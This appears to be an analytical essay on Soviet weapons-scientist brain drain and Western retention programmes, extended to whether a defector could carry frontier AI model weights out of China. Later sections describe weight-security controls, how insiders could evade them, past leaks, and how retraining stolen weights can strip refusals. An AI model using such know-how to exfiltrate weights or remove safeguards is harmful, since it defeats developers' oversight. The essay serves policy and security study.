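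There is less evidence that anyone accepted. Scientists told The New York Times that at least five of their colleagues had gone to work in Iran, and the director of a Biopreparat institute gave Alibek the same number. The two reports may come from the same few people. Neither names the scientists or describes their work in Iran.

The most alarming claims had the weakest support. In 1995 The Sunday Times reported that Iran had made a "quantum leap forward" in biological weapons by hiring Russians. In January 1999 the National Council of Resistance, which opposes Iran's government, said that a general it named had recruited several Russian experts, some on one-year contracts. Those details make the claim easier to check, but the council had an obvious reason to make Iran's government look dangerous, just as the Iraqi National Congress had with Saddam Hussein's government.

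The best-known nuclear case, that of Vyacheslav Danilenko, is disputed. He worked for three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute, and in 2011 reports linked him to Iran's nuclear programme. According to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011), he denied helping the programme and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. He could have learned something useful to a bomb-maker during his career, but his career alone doesn't show that he passed it on.

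The best evidence for Iraq concerns a piece of equipment. In the autumn of 1997, UNSCOM inspectors found a confidential document in an Iraqi ministry about long negotiations with an official Russian delegation, which had ended in July 1995 with a deal for a 5,000-litre fermentation vessel. Iraq said the vessel was for making animal feed, the same cover story it had used for Al Hakam. Tucker could not establish whether Russia ever delivered it. Alibek's claims about colleagues in Iraq and North Korea were hearsay.

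An expert could also help a foreign programme without leaving Russia. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration to "brain drain through training", in which foreigners come to study at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. This case is better documented than most because Russia itself acted on it.

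Tucker also suspected that some scientists were "moonlighting by modem", advising foreign weapons projects by email or fax, but he gave no examples. Alibek obtained an advertisement from a Moscow company that offered genetically engineered strains of tularaemia by mail order. The company's president, who had worked at Obolensk, said the strains would be useful for making vaccines.

### How a receiving government holds on to what a defector knows

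A receiving government can ask a defector to sign a secrecy agreement, give him a new identity, find him work under its supervision and review what he writes before he publishes it. These measures all depend heavily on his cooperation.

A secrecy agreement is a promise not to reveal certain information, usually backed by the threat of prosecution or the loss of benefits. In the summer of 1995, a man who said he represented the South Korean government met Alibek at a café in Maryland. He wanted help defending his country against North Korean germ weapons and told Alibek he could make a lot of money in Seoul. Alibek was still under some obligation to the people who had helped him leave Russia, but whether he honoured it was up to him. He suggested that the man apply through official channels in Washington, and never heard from him again.

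A new identity can protect a defector from revenge and from recruiters, but it is a poor solution for a scientist, whose degrees and publications are in his old name. Kanatjan Alibekov became Ken Alibek, which would not have hidden him from anyone looking seriously. In the late 1990s he arranged to meet a visiting Biopreparat institute director at a hotel near the Pentagon. The director advised him never to return to Moscow, where someone could have him killed for $10,000. Alibek thought it ludicrous that his old superior, Yury Kalinin, would hire a killer.

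Supervised work is probably the most useful of these measures, because it gives a defector an income and a reason to stay on good terms with his hosts. Both Soviet defectors had such work at first but later ran private companies, where officials had less control over them.

Officials who review a manuscript can ask the author to remove technical details or anything that would identify a source, but they cannot review a conversation. They may also be tempted to suppress opinions that are merely inconvenient, as when American officials warned Alibek against speaking too bluntly about Russia.

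A government must admit the expert before it can use any of these measures. American immigration law has long barred people on grounds, such as membership of a Communist party, that would exclude many senior Soviet scientists. Since 1949 the CIA has been able to obtain exceptions, under a provision now in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code. The agency's director, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service must agree that admitting a particular foreigner serves national security or is essential to intelligence work. The foreigner and his immediate family can then settle permanently, even if other laws would keep them out.

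The limit is 100 people a year, including relatives. If officials used this power for Alibekov, his family took five of the places. While the bill was before Congress, the CIA called 100 a very limited number and argued that the Armed Services Committee should handle the provision because it was not really immigration law.

Congress created a much wider route in October 1992, the month Alibekov arrived. The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992* let scientists and engineers from the former Soviet republics apply for permanent residence without a job offer from an American employer. They needed to have expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields, or to be working on defence projects in those fields. The attorney general could treat them as people of "exceptional ability", a category that normally requires a job offer.

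The programme was first limited to 750 scientists (Federal Register, 1995), and Congress later raised the limit to 950. Spouses and children did not count towards it. The programme ran for four years and then lapsed until September 2002, when Congress revived it for another four. It was therefore closed when the rouble collapsed in August 1998 and even senior Russian scientists stopped receiving their salaries.

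A visa did not guarantee a suitable job. Eisner, in *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists*, described people who had done secret military research in the Soviet Union and were looking for work in America. He argued that they could contribute to the American economy, but that each could also be valuable to a weapons programme in a country such as Iraq. Even if all 950 visas went to weapons experts, they would cover only a small fraction of the tens of thousands who had worked on Soviet weapons.

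### Paying experts to stay at home

Western governments therefore spent far more on keeping experts where they were. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Obolensk lost 54 per cent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, and Vector lost about 3,500 people.

American help began with a 1991 law named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Several departments divided the work, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The Defense Department ran Cooperative Threat Reduction, which helped Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan store and dismantle weapons and secure dangerous materials. The State Department managed the American share of two science centres, in Moscow and Kyiv, which paid the experts. The Energy Department ran its own programme to create civilian jobs.

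The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow was the larger of the two centres. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed in 1992 to set it up, and the agreement took effect provisionally in March 1994, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the centre funded the ones it approved. A typical grant in the 1990s was worth $400 to $700 a month, several times a Russian scientist's salary but far less than Iran's best offers.

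Biologists had to wait for much of this help. The centre began with nuclear and missile experts, and by 1996 only 4 per cent of its projects involved people from the biological weapons programme. Tucker put the biologists' share at about 15 per cent in 1998. He must have meant their share of projects or money, because he also wrote that they made up 1,055 of the 17,800 grant holders, or 6 per cent.

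GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reported that Congress had provided $227 million for the two centres since 1994. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* later reported that about 74,000 people had worked on the Moscow centre's projects, which had cost all donors more than $860 million. Life-science projects accounted for $234 million of that and involved about 10,000 biologists.

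The ISTC's *Fact Sheet* puts total funding by the end of 2017 at more than $1.2 billion, but only $569.4 million of that went to researchers as grants. The grants averaged about $7,500 for each of 76,000 scientists over more than two decades, an amount that someone on the highest reported Iranian salary would have earned in six weeks.

### Whether the money worked

In *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998), Alessi and Lehman called the centre a success because it had kept thousands of weapons scientists at home doing peaceful research. But the number of people it paid does not show how many would otherwise have left. Very few biologists had grants before 1996, yet there was no mass exodus. In *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), Schweitzer wrote that few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen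 in Russian cities.

Some critics feared that the grants could help Russia keep its weapons teams together. According to a 1996 assessment by the National Academies, congressional auditors had warned that the grants did not cover all of a scientist's time, and most recipients still worked at institutes that did weapons research. They could therefore divide their time between peaceful research and weapons work. Supporters replied that Russia would go on studying dangerous germs anyway, and that joint projects let American scientists into laboratories that had been top secret. Western inspectors had needed months of negotiation for a brief look at four such sites in 1991, so this access was valuable even if the grants stopped no one from emigrating.

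The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention programme had trouble showing whom it had helped. It claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists and created 2,790 lasting private-sector jobs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined payment records for about 6,450 of the scientists in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). More than half had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. The department had counted 350 new jobs at one institute, but managers there said they had employed only 160 people, mostly part-time.

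The auditors did not choose projects at random, so the true proportion without weapons experience may have been different. Some Russians may also have been reluctant to declare secret work on a form that would go to Americans. But officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, though it was not meant for that. A senior Russian nuclear official said the country no longer needed the programme. Meanwhile, the Energy Department had extended it to scientists in Iraq and Libya.

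Better evidence comes from a survey of Russian scientists by Deborah Ball, of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. In a PONARS Eurasia policy memo, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, they wrote that they did the survey because they had seen no evidence that the programmes were effective. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), they reported that about a fifth of the scientists would consider working in what American officials called a rogue state.

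Ball had described the survey in a lecture in Washington in December 2004, published as *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. She and Gerber questioned more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied. Overall, 21 per cent were willing to consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. Among grant holders the figure was 12 per cent, compared with 25 per cent among everyone else. (Two equal groups with those rates would average 18.5 per cent, so Ball may have adjusted the comparison for other differences or left some people out.)

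With roughly 300 people in each group, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the grants may not have caused it, because Western donors did not award them at random, and the scientists who won them may already have had better prospects or more friends in the West. Ball and Gerber partly addressed this by comparing Western grant holders with scientists who had only Russian grants, since they were also good enough to win funding. The Western group was still less willing to go. A comparison with rejected applicants would have been more convincing, but there were only about 70 of them.

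The survey also left out the core of Russia's nuclear weapons programme, because the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes. Many respondents had never worked on weapons. Those who had were as willing to move as the others, but older scientists were less willing than younger ones. The age difference partly justifies the Energy Department's payments to young scientists, though those with no weapons experience would have had less to sell.

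A scientist who told an interviewer that he would consider working in Iran did not necessarily have an offer or any plans to move. If 21 per cent of Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers had felt the same way, about 1,900 would have been open to working there, yet the reports from Iran mention about five. The survey may also have missed people who seriously planned to go, since they had good reason to hide it. Grant holders had a further reason to give a reassuring answer, particularly if they knew that the State Department's science centre programme was paying for the survey.

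The grants probably made foreign offers less tempting for some people, but family ties and the chance of other work at home seem to have mattered more. Russia also continued to restrict travel by people who knew state secrets. Most of the scientists in the survey approved of controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad.

Russia eventually decided it no longer wanted the help. President Dmitri Medvedev announced in August 2010 that the country would leave the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. By April 2011, officials were negotiating to close the centre's Moscow headquarters (The Moscow Times, 2011). The centre continued without Russia, and its members renewed the agreement in 2015 with a broader mission. The ISTC now puts its total funding at more than $1.6 billion.

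Some Western rules now drive Russian scientists away, the opposite of what the 1992 visa law did. In September 2025, the European Union tightened export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. T-invariant's *The Passport Black Mark* reports that companies and universities have responded by rejecting Russians, including students who opposed the war in Ukraine and fled in 2022 and 2023. Some have moved to China or Arab countries instead. They are not weapons experts, but a weapons expert trying to move from Russia to Europe would probably be rejected too.

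## Could a defector get model weights out of a closed state?

Western governments paid Soviet weapons scientists to stay at home because a scientist who emigrated took his skill with him. An AI company's most valuable product is a file of model weights, which someone can copy without having the skill to make it. A defector might therefore bring out the model itself, whereas Vladimir Pasechnik, Kanatjan Alibekov and Hussein Kamel did not bring out weapons.

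The argument that this could happen, and that it would be dangerous, has five premises:

1. A closed state holds weights that outsiders lack.
2. Someone with access to them wants to leave, and can.
3. A copy of the weights can leave too.
4. The copy works for whoever receives it.
5. It reaches someone more dangerous than the state that held it.

All five premises have to be true, so the conclusion can be unlikely even if each premise is fairly likely. To take an invented figure, if each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent. This is why it is worth testing the premises separately. The first three determine whether a copy gets out at all. The other two concern hardware, how quickly models go out of date, and who the recipients are.

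China is the natural country to test them on because it has the strongest AI developers outside the United States. But it is only partly closed when it comes to AI. The government increasingly restricts where AI companies' senior staff may travel, but the companies publish many of their best models, whereas the Soviet Union guarded both its people and their work.

### Weights that outsiders lack

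Anyone can download the weights of open models, so getting them doesn't require a defector. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, November 2026) reported that the start-up Moonshot AI had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public.

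Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of ability, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two of OpenAI's models. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

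These figures compare published models with the best closed ones, which are mostly American. They do not measure Chinese laboratories' private models, but they do suggest a limit on how much a thief would gain by stealing one. If no Chinese laboratory has a private model better than the best one on sale anywhere, someone who stole China's best private weights would be at most three to ten months ahead of someone who downloaded a published model. The limit would not apply if a Chinese laboratory had secretly overtaken everyone else, or had trained a model to be exceptionally good at one dangerous task.

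A defector would therefore add something only if he brought a company's unreleased weights, weights the state had stolen from abroad, or weights trained for a special purpose.

Every developer has unreleased weights at times, because it tests a model before publishing it. Companies also keep some models closed for commercial reasons. In 2025, for example, Alibaba sold access to its large Qwen3-Max model without publishing the weights.

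On 3 December, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy on when it would hold back model weights for safety, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It can publish a model under its standard procedures if the model is weaker than the strongest open one in all four. If the model equals or beats the strongest open one in any area, DeepSeek must first reduce the risks, test the model without the safety filters that run on its own servers, and get approval from an ethics committee.

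The strictest rules apply to a model that matches the leading closed ones in any of the four areas. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek may not publish such a model's weights without documented evidence that the model stays safely below its red lines. DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website, so it could sell access to a model while keeping the weights private. A thief might want those weights in particular, since DeepSeek would be withholding them because of what the model could do.

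So far this is only a possibility. The policy is a few days old and relies on expert judgement rather than fixed limits, and DeepSeek says it is still committed to open weights. Neither ChinaTechNews nor TechNode names a model that the company has withheld under the policy.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). They told companies to register exports of those technologies in the meantime, but exempted anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the commerce ministry had promised nearly automatic licences for open-source releases. The ministry also said that letting foreigners use a controlled model over the internet would not count as exporting it.

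Companies could evidently still publish under these rules. Within a week, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But the policy may change. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that President Xi Jinping had called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a speech that July, and concluded that China had not yet decided how to balance them. If the government came to favour control, Chinese laboratories would hold more unpublished weights, so a defector would have more to take.

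There is some indirect evidence of specially trained models. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work and critical information infrastructure. Officials presumably expected these systems to exist if they proposed banning their export. The ban is not evidence that any of them is especially capable, but a foreign intelligence service might want one mainly for the information it retained from the secret data.

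A closed state might also hold weights it had stolen from a foreign company. A defector who took a copy to the company's home country would give that country no new capability but would reveal the theft. In another country, the copy could be new and valuable.

Recent accusations against Chinese laboratories have concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This passes on some of the original model's abilities, but the copier never sees its weights. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for this purpose.

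So Chinese laboratories almost certainly hold some weights that outsiders lack. There is much less reason to think those weights are far better than the ones anyone can download.

### Staff who want to leave, and can

China tightened its limits on travel by AI staff several times in 2026. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported in May that the controls had begun at DeepSeek earlier in the year, and that leading researchers at other companies now also had to surrender their passports to their employers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, said that people whom government agencies had identified as strategically important, including some at Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before travelling abroad.

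*怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, and InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) both reported that by September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. Both articles relayed a Bloomberg report of 28 September, so they count as one source. Bloomberg's informants did not describe a complete ban, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to the relatives of everyone whose own travel is restricted.

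The government also issued general rules on leaving the country, which took effect on 15 September. *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials can stop a citizen from leaving if he has broken the rules on technology exports and endangered industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime against national security while abroad can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after he returns. HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation, noted that Chinese embassies and provincial governments would take part in such decisions. The ban on leaving again might worry an engineer who talked too freely at a foreign conference, but it would not deter a defector, who would not be planning to return.

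The Soviet and Iraqi cases suggest that travel permits are a weaker barrier than they seem. Pasechnik left the country on a purchasing trip and Kamel on the pretext of a conference. Senior people in any field can usually find a respectable reason to travel. An AI company that wants to sell its products abroad, buy equipment or hire foreigners will also have to send people overseas.

Controls on families might work better on some people than on others. Alibekov, who went back to Moscow to fetch his wife and children, might never have left for good if Russian officials had insisted on approving their travel. But Pasechnik defected without his family.

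Someone must also want to leave. Chinese AI engineers work in a prestigious and growing industry, and most of them do not make secret weapons. They probably have less reason to leave than a Soviet germ-weapons scientist did, though the travel limits could give them a reason.

The limits may also change who stays. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by InternetUA, ambitious specialists might have to decide early in their careers whether to remain in China or move abroad. Early emigrants take their education with them, but they have not yet had much access to a leading laboratory's secrets. Those who stay will on average be more content, but a few may change their minds after they have become too important to travel freely.

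It is harder to judge whether a dissatisfied person would also have access to the weights. Thousands of a company's employees may use a model every day, but fewer can alter it, and fewer still can read the whole weights file. Only people in this last group could copy the weights, and companies seldom say how many there are.

The people who have such access may not be the most senior. An engineer who maintains the computers that run a model may be able to read the weights file even if the company's founder cannot. The reported travel limits apply to founders, executives and top researchers, so an ordinary engineer might find it easier to travel abroad, unless officials have restricted engineers too.

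China has so many AI staff that someone with access to valuable weights very likely wants to leave. Some of these people could probably manage it, since travel is still possible with permission. But the government can watch a small group closely, and someone who asks to travel soon after an unexplained transfer of data would attract suspicion.

### A file too large to remember

Computers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that size, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits a weight, the same model takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

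Some recent Chinese models are larger. Tunguz, an investor who follows the industry, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion. The largest version of LLaMA, the American company Meta's 2023 model, had 65 billion.

| Model | Weights | Size at 16 bits each | Size at 4 bits each | Time to recite, at one weight a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 130 gigabytes | 33 gigabytes | 2,100 years |
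| A model with a trillion weights | 1 trillion | 2 terabytes | 500 gigabytes | 31,700 years |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4.8 terabytes | 1.2 terabytes | 76,100 years |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes | 88,700 years |

The figures in the last column come from dividing by about 31.6 million, the number of seconds in a year. They rule out bringing out a modern model in one's memory, as Pasechnik and Alibekov did with what they knew, because no debriefing could be long enough to recover it.

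Carrying the weights on paper would hardly be better. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values, so a single character can represent it. At 3,000 characters a page, a trillion weights would fill more than 330 million pages. The papers from Kamel's farm, a million pages at most, needed a convoy of lorries. A digital copy, however, is far more portable than any archive of the 1990s.

A defector who carries only his memories never has to do anything suspicious to acquire them. Pasechnik learned about the Soviet programme by doing his job, and the KGB had nothing to notice until he failed to come home. Someone who wants to leave with weights must first copy a very large file that he has no ordinary reason to copy, while the police can still arrest him, and then get both himself and the copy out of the country.

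RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on security and AI for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report argued that the size of the largest models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. It also pointed out that most people who work with a model do not need to read its weights freely. A company can therefore build what RAND calls copy-resistant interfaces, through which employees can, for instance, send the model a question and get an answer while the weights stay on a guarded computer.

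By the same logic, a company can keep only a few copies of the weights, let few people near them and require a second person to approve any access. It can also look for unusual transfers and limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) that it had introduced two-person approval and early limits on outgoing data.

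Limiting how fast data can leave the network works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose a company capped outgoing data at one megabyte per second, which is enough for a great deal of text. A 500-gigabyte copy of the weights would then take nearly six days to leave, and a two-terabyte copy more than three weeks, so the guards would have that long to notice. A company that serves millions of customers would need a higher limit.

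All these measures are weaker against someone whose job gives him access. Anthropic's 2025 security standard was meant to stop employees who had no access to the systems that process weights, but it explicitly did not cover those who had it. The standard may have changed since, but no company can shut out everyone who maintains its computers, so it must partly rely on choosing trustworthy people and having them check one another.

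Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examined how companies could protect the methods behind their models, such as a better way to train one. The experts consulted for the report rated human spying and careless staff as serious risks, whatever the adversary's resources. It describes five levels of protection. At the third, a company would run a formal programme to detect disloyal or careless insiders. The two highest would involve isolated buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communications.

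These levels rest on expert judgement rather than on tests of which measures stop thieves. Under them, an American company that wanted the strongest protection would have to treat its researchers somewhat as the Soviet Union treated its weapons scientists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies could do all of this without government help. China's government has already imposed some of the travel limits, but Chinese companies may still guard their files poorly, since travel limits do not secure a company's computers.

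Unlike weights, methods can also leave in a defector's memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. An engineer who remembered a few such improvements could save a foreign laboratory a lot of time and money, and no airport search would find them. RAND's earlier report made a similar point about a model's architecture, the structure developers choose before training begins, which is small enough for an engineer to remember. A defector from an AI laboratory would therefore most easily bring out an account of its work and technical skill, as Alibekov did from his programme.

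Weights can also leave without a defector. If an employee managed to send a copy over a network, he could stay in his job and send the next model too. A foreign intelligence service would usually prefer such a spy in place to a defector. Defecting with a drive makes more sense if the laboratory's network is closely guarded, or if the employee took the copy on his own initiative to have something to offer the country that takes him in. He could also explain to that country's officials what the file was and how his colleagues had used it.

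The size of the weights would not stop a defector from taking a copy. Whether a copy would get out depends on how carefully the laboratory guards them, and outsiders know little about that, especially in China.

### What has left AI companies so far

RAND's 2024 report counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked and could not be recalled. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral.

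In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files on a public forum, where anyone could download them. The leak is good evidence that weights are easy to pass on and impossible to take back. We can infer little from it about guarded laboratories, because Meta had already sent the weights to many people outside the company.

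Mistral's model appeared online in January 2024. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantized (compressed) version of an older model. Here too, the developer had shared the weights before they leaked. But the case shows that people will share a compressed copy and find it useful, so a thief would not necessarily need the full-sized file.

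Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, took confidential files from the company's network. According to the US Justice Department, he uploaded more than 1,000 of them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, while he was developing ties with two technology companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets.

The secrets in Ding's case concerned the chips and software of the data centres where Google trains and runs its models, and did not include any model's weights. Like A. Q. Khan's centrifuge drawings, they would have been useful mainly to people who could build something with them. Google discovered the uploads only in late 2023, after it learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It is worrying that an insider at a very capable company copied secrets for a year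 before anyone noticed, but documents are much smaller than a large model, and a company is more likely to notice a transfer of several hundred gigabytes.

The authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. He has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the engineer was trying to record conversations, which can reveal plans and methods but not model weights, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose secrets this way.

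None of these four cases involved a defector from a closed state. LLaMA's and Mistral's weights leaked from people the companies had chosen to share them with. The two engineers worked at leading American companies and were accused of taking things other than weights. This fits RAND's view that weights are easier to guard than knowledge, though four cases are too few to prove it.

They are also cases that became public. Meta and Mistral could not have hidden leaks of weights that anyone could download, and American prosecutors had to describe their evidence in court. A foreign government that received weights from a defector would have good reason to keep quiet, as Britain did about Pasechnik for three years. The state the defector left might also keep quiet, to avoid admitting that its controls had failed.

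## Would the weights work for whoever received them?

A. Q. Khan promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but the country never assembled one. Someone who received a stolen AI model would have far less to assemble, because many companies sell or rent out the computers that run such models. But the weights are useless without the model's design, code to run it, suitable chips, electricity and people who can make all of these work together. The argument's fourth premise, that the copy would work for its recipient, is true only if the recipient has them all.

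### What has to come with the file

The design determines how a computer combines the weights to turn a question into an answer, and the running code carries out those steps on a particular make of chip. Anyone who downloads a popular open-weight model can usually get both for free.

Somebody still has to write the code that runs the weights. vLLM is a free program for running models, and its developers had to adapt it before it could run Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a redesign of how the program stores text that a model has already read, and new code for several parts of the calculation. Kimi K3 also needs its questions in an exact format, which a separate small program produces. A thief who took only the weights of an unpublished model with an equally unusual design would have to work all of this out without help from the model's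 developers.

An insider would therefore want the code too. The code is tiny compared with the weights, so if he could get the weights out, he could probably take both. If he defected, he could explain whatever the code left unclear, as Khan could with his centrifuge drawings.

Running a very large model takes some skill even with published instructions. On Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a user described getting Kimi K3 to work on 16 H200s, Nvidia chips older than those most of the instructions assumed. With vLLM, a program for running models, the weights filled nearly all of each chip's memory and left too little for anything else. The user switched to a rival program and fixed two faults in how the machines worked together, and the model then started in 13 minutes. A good computer engineer can solve problems like these, whereas an excellent astrophysicist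 reportedly needs about ten years to become a nuclear weapons designer.

### What it costs to run

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. To run at a useful speed, it should fit in the memory of the accelerators, the chips that do its calculations. A server with eight H200 accelerators has 1,128 gigabytes of this memory, 141 on each chip, so the weights just fit.

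CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computers, lists such a server at $65.12 an hour, or about $47,000 for a 30-day month. It charges $23.68 an hour for spare capacity, which a customer may lose at short notice. In the summer of 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a similar server at $47.76 an hour in most regions for customers who reserved it. Such a server would draw roughly ten kilowatts at full load, about as much as eight American homes use on average.

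In practice, one server is too small for this example, because the remaining 128 gigabytes must hold the model's working memory for every conversation, which usually grows as the conversation gets longer. According to the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*, Moonshot's trillion-weight Kimi K2 needs at least 16 H200s to run at 8 bits and handle long texts, which doubles the rent. Quantization brings the cost back down. Moonshot released a later trillion-weight version, Kimi K2.6, in a 4-bit form, according to Lushbinary's *Self-Host Kimi K2.6* (2026). Moonshot AI's instructions include an example that runs it on a single server with eight H200s.

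Kimi K3 is much larger. Hyperstack, another rental company, measured its file at 1,561 gigabytes. vLLM's developers say it can "barely fit" on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and CoreWeave charges $150.40 an hour for such a server. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older chips for $64 an hour. Spheron, which also rents out chips, quotes the model's documentation as recommending 64 accelerators or more, but that is for serving many users quickly. A single user who can accept slower responses needs far fewer.

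Serving thousands of users at once would take far more chips. The person who ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200s got 16.8 tokens a second for a single request (a token is a word or part of a word). With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second, or fewer than three for each request. A recipient who wanted to run 5,000 AI agents at once, each at that speed, would need 93 such groups of chips, or nearly 1,500 H200s. Renting them at CoreWeave's standard prices would cost about $12,000 an hour, or $106 million a year, and they would draw nearly two megawatts, not counting cooling.

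| What the recipient runs | Chips | Rent per hour at CoreWeave's standard prices |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at 4 bits, for one user | 8 H200s | $65 |
| A trillion weights at 8 bits, with long texts | 16 H200s | $130 |
| Kimi K3, for one user | 8 B300s | $150 |
| Kimi K3, for 5,000 slow agents at once | About 1,500 H200s | About $12,000 |

The last row is probably too high for an expert operator, because the total speed was still rising when the user's test stopped at 54 requests. Newer chips and better code also make a large difference. vLLM's developers reached 370 tokens a second for one user on 16 newer Nvidia chips, after adding a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead.

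A recipient with enough money may still be unable to find the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand rentals of every type of chip were sold out early in 2026, and that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, had risen by almost 40 per cent in five months. A recipient who wanted secrecy would also dislike renting, because it leaves payment records and puts the stolen file on somebody else's computer. A government with its own data centre has neither problem. A small group could afford to run a stolen model for a few people, but usually not to run thousands of copies.

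### What stays behind with the operator

When people use a model through its developer's website, the developer can check who they are, watch for misuse, filter dangerous questions and answers, and close accounts. None of these safeguards is in the weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, so a copy would refuse them too, but further training can weaken those refusals.

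The developer cannot see what the recipient asks the model, limit how much he uses it or withdraw it. An intelligence agency could give the model secret documents without showing them to a foreign company. But the recipient does not get the developer's later improvements or any tools that ran on the developer's own computers, such as a search service.

A recipient could get the same privacy and freedom from safeguards by running an open-weight model, so stolen weights are worth the extra trouble only if the model is more capable than the open ones.

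### How long the advantage lasts

Knowledge of how to produce germ weapons goes out of date slowly. William Patrick stopped making them in 1969, yet 23 years later he understood Kanatjan Alibekov's production figures well enough to be horrified by them. The organisms and the basic problem of growing them in quantity had not changed much.

An AI model loses its advantage much faster. Raschka looked at major open-weight releases over about two and a half years and measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

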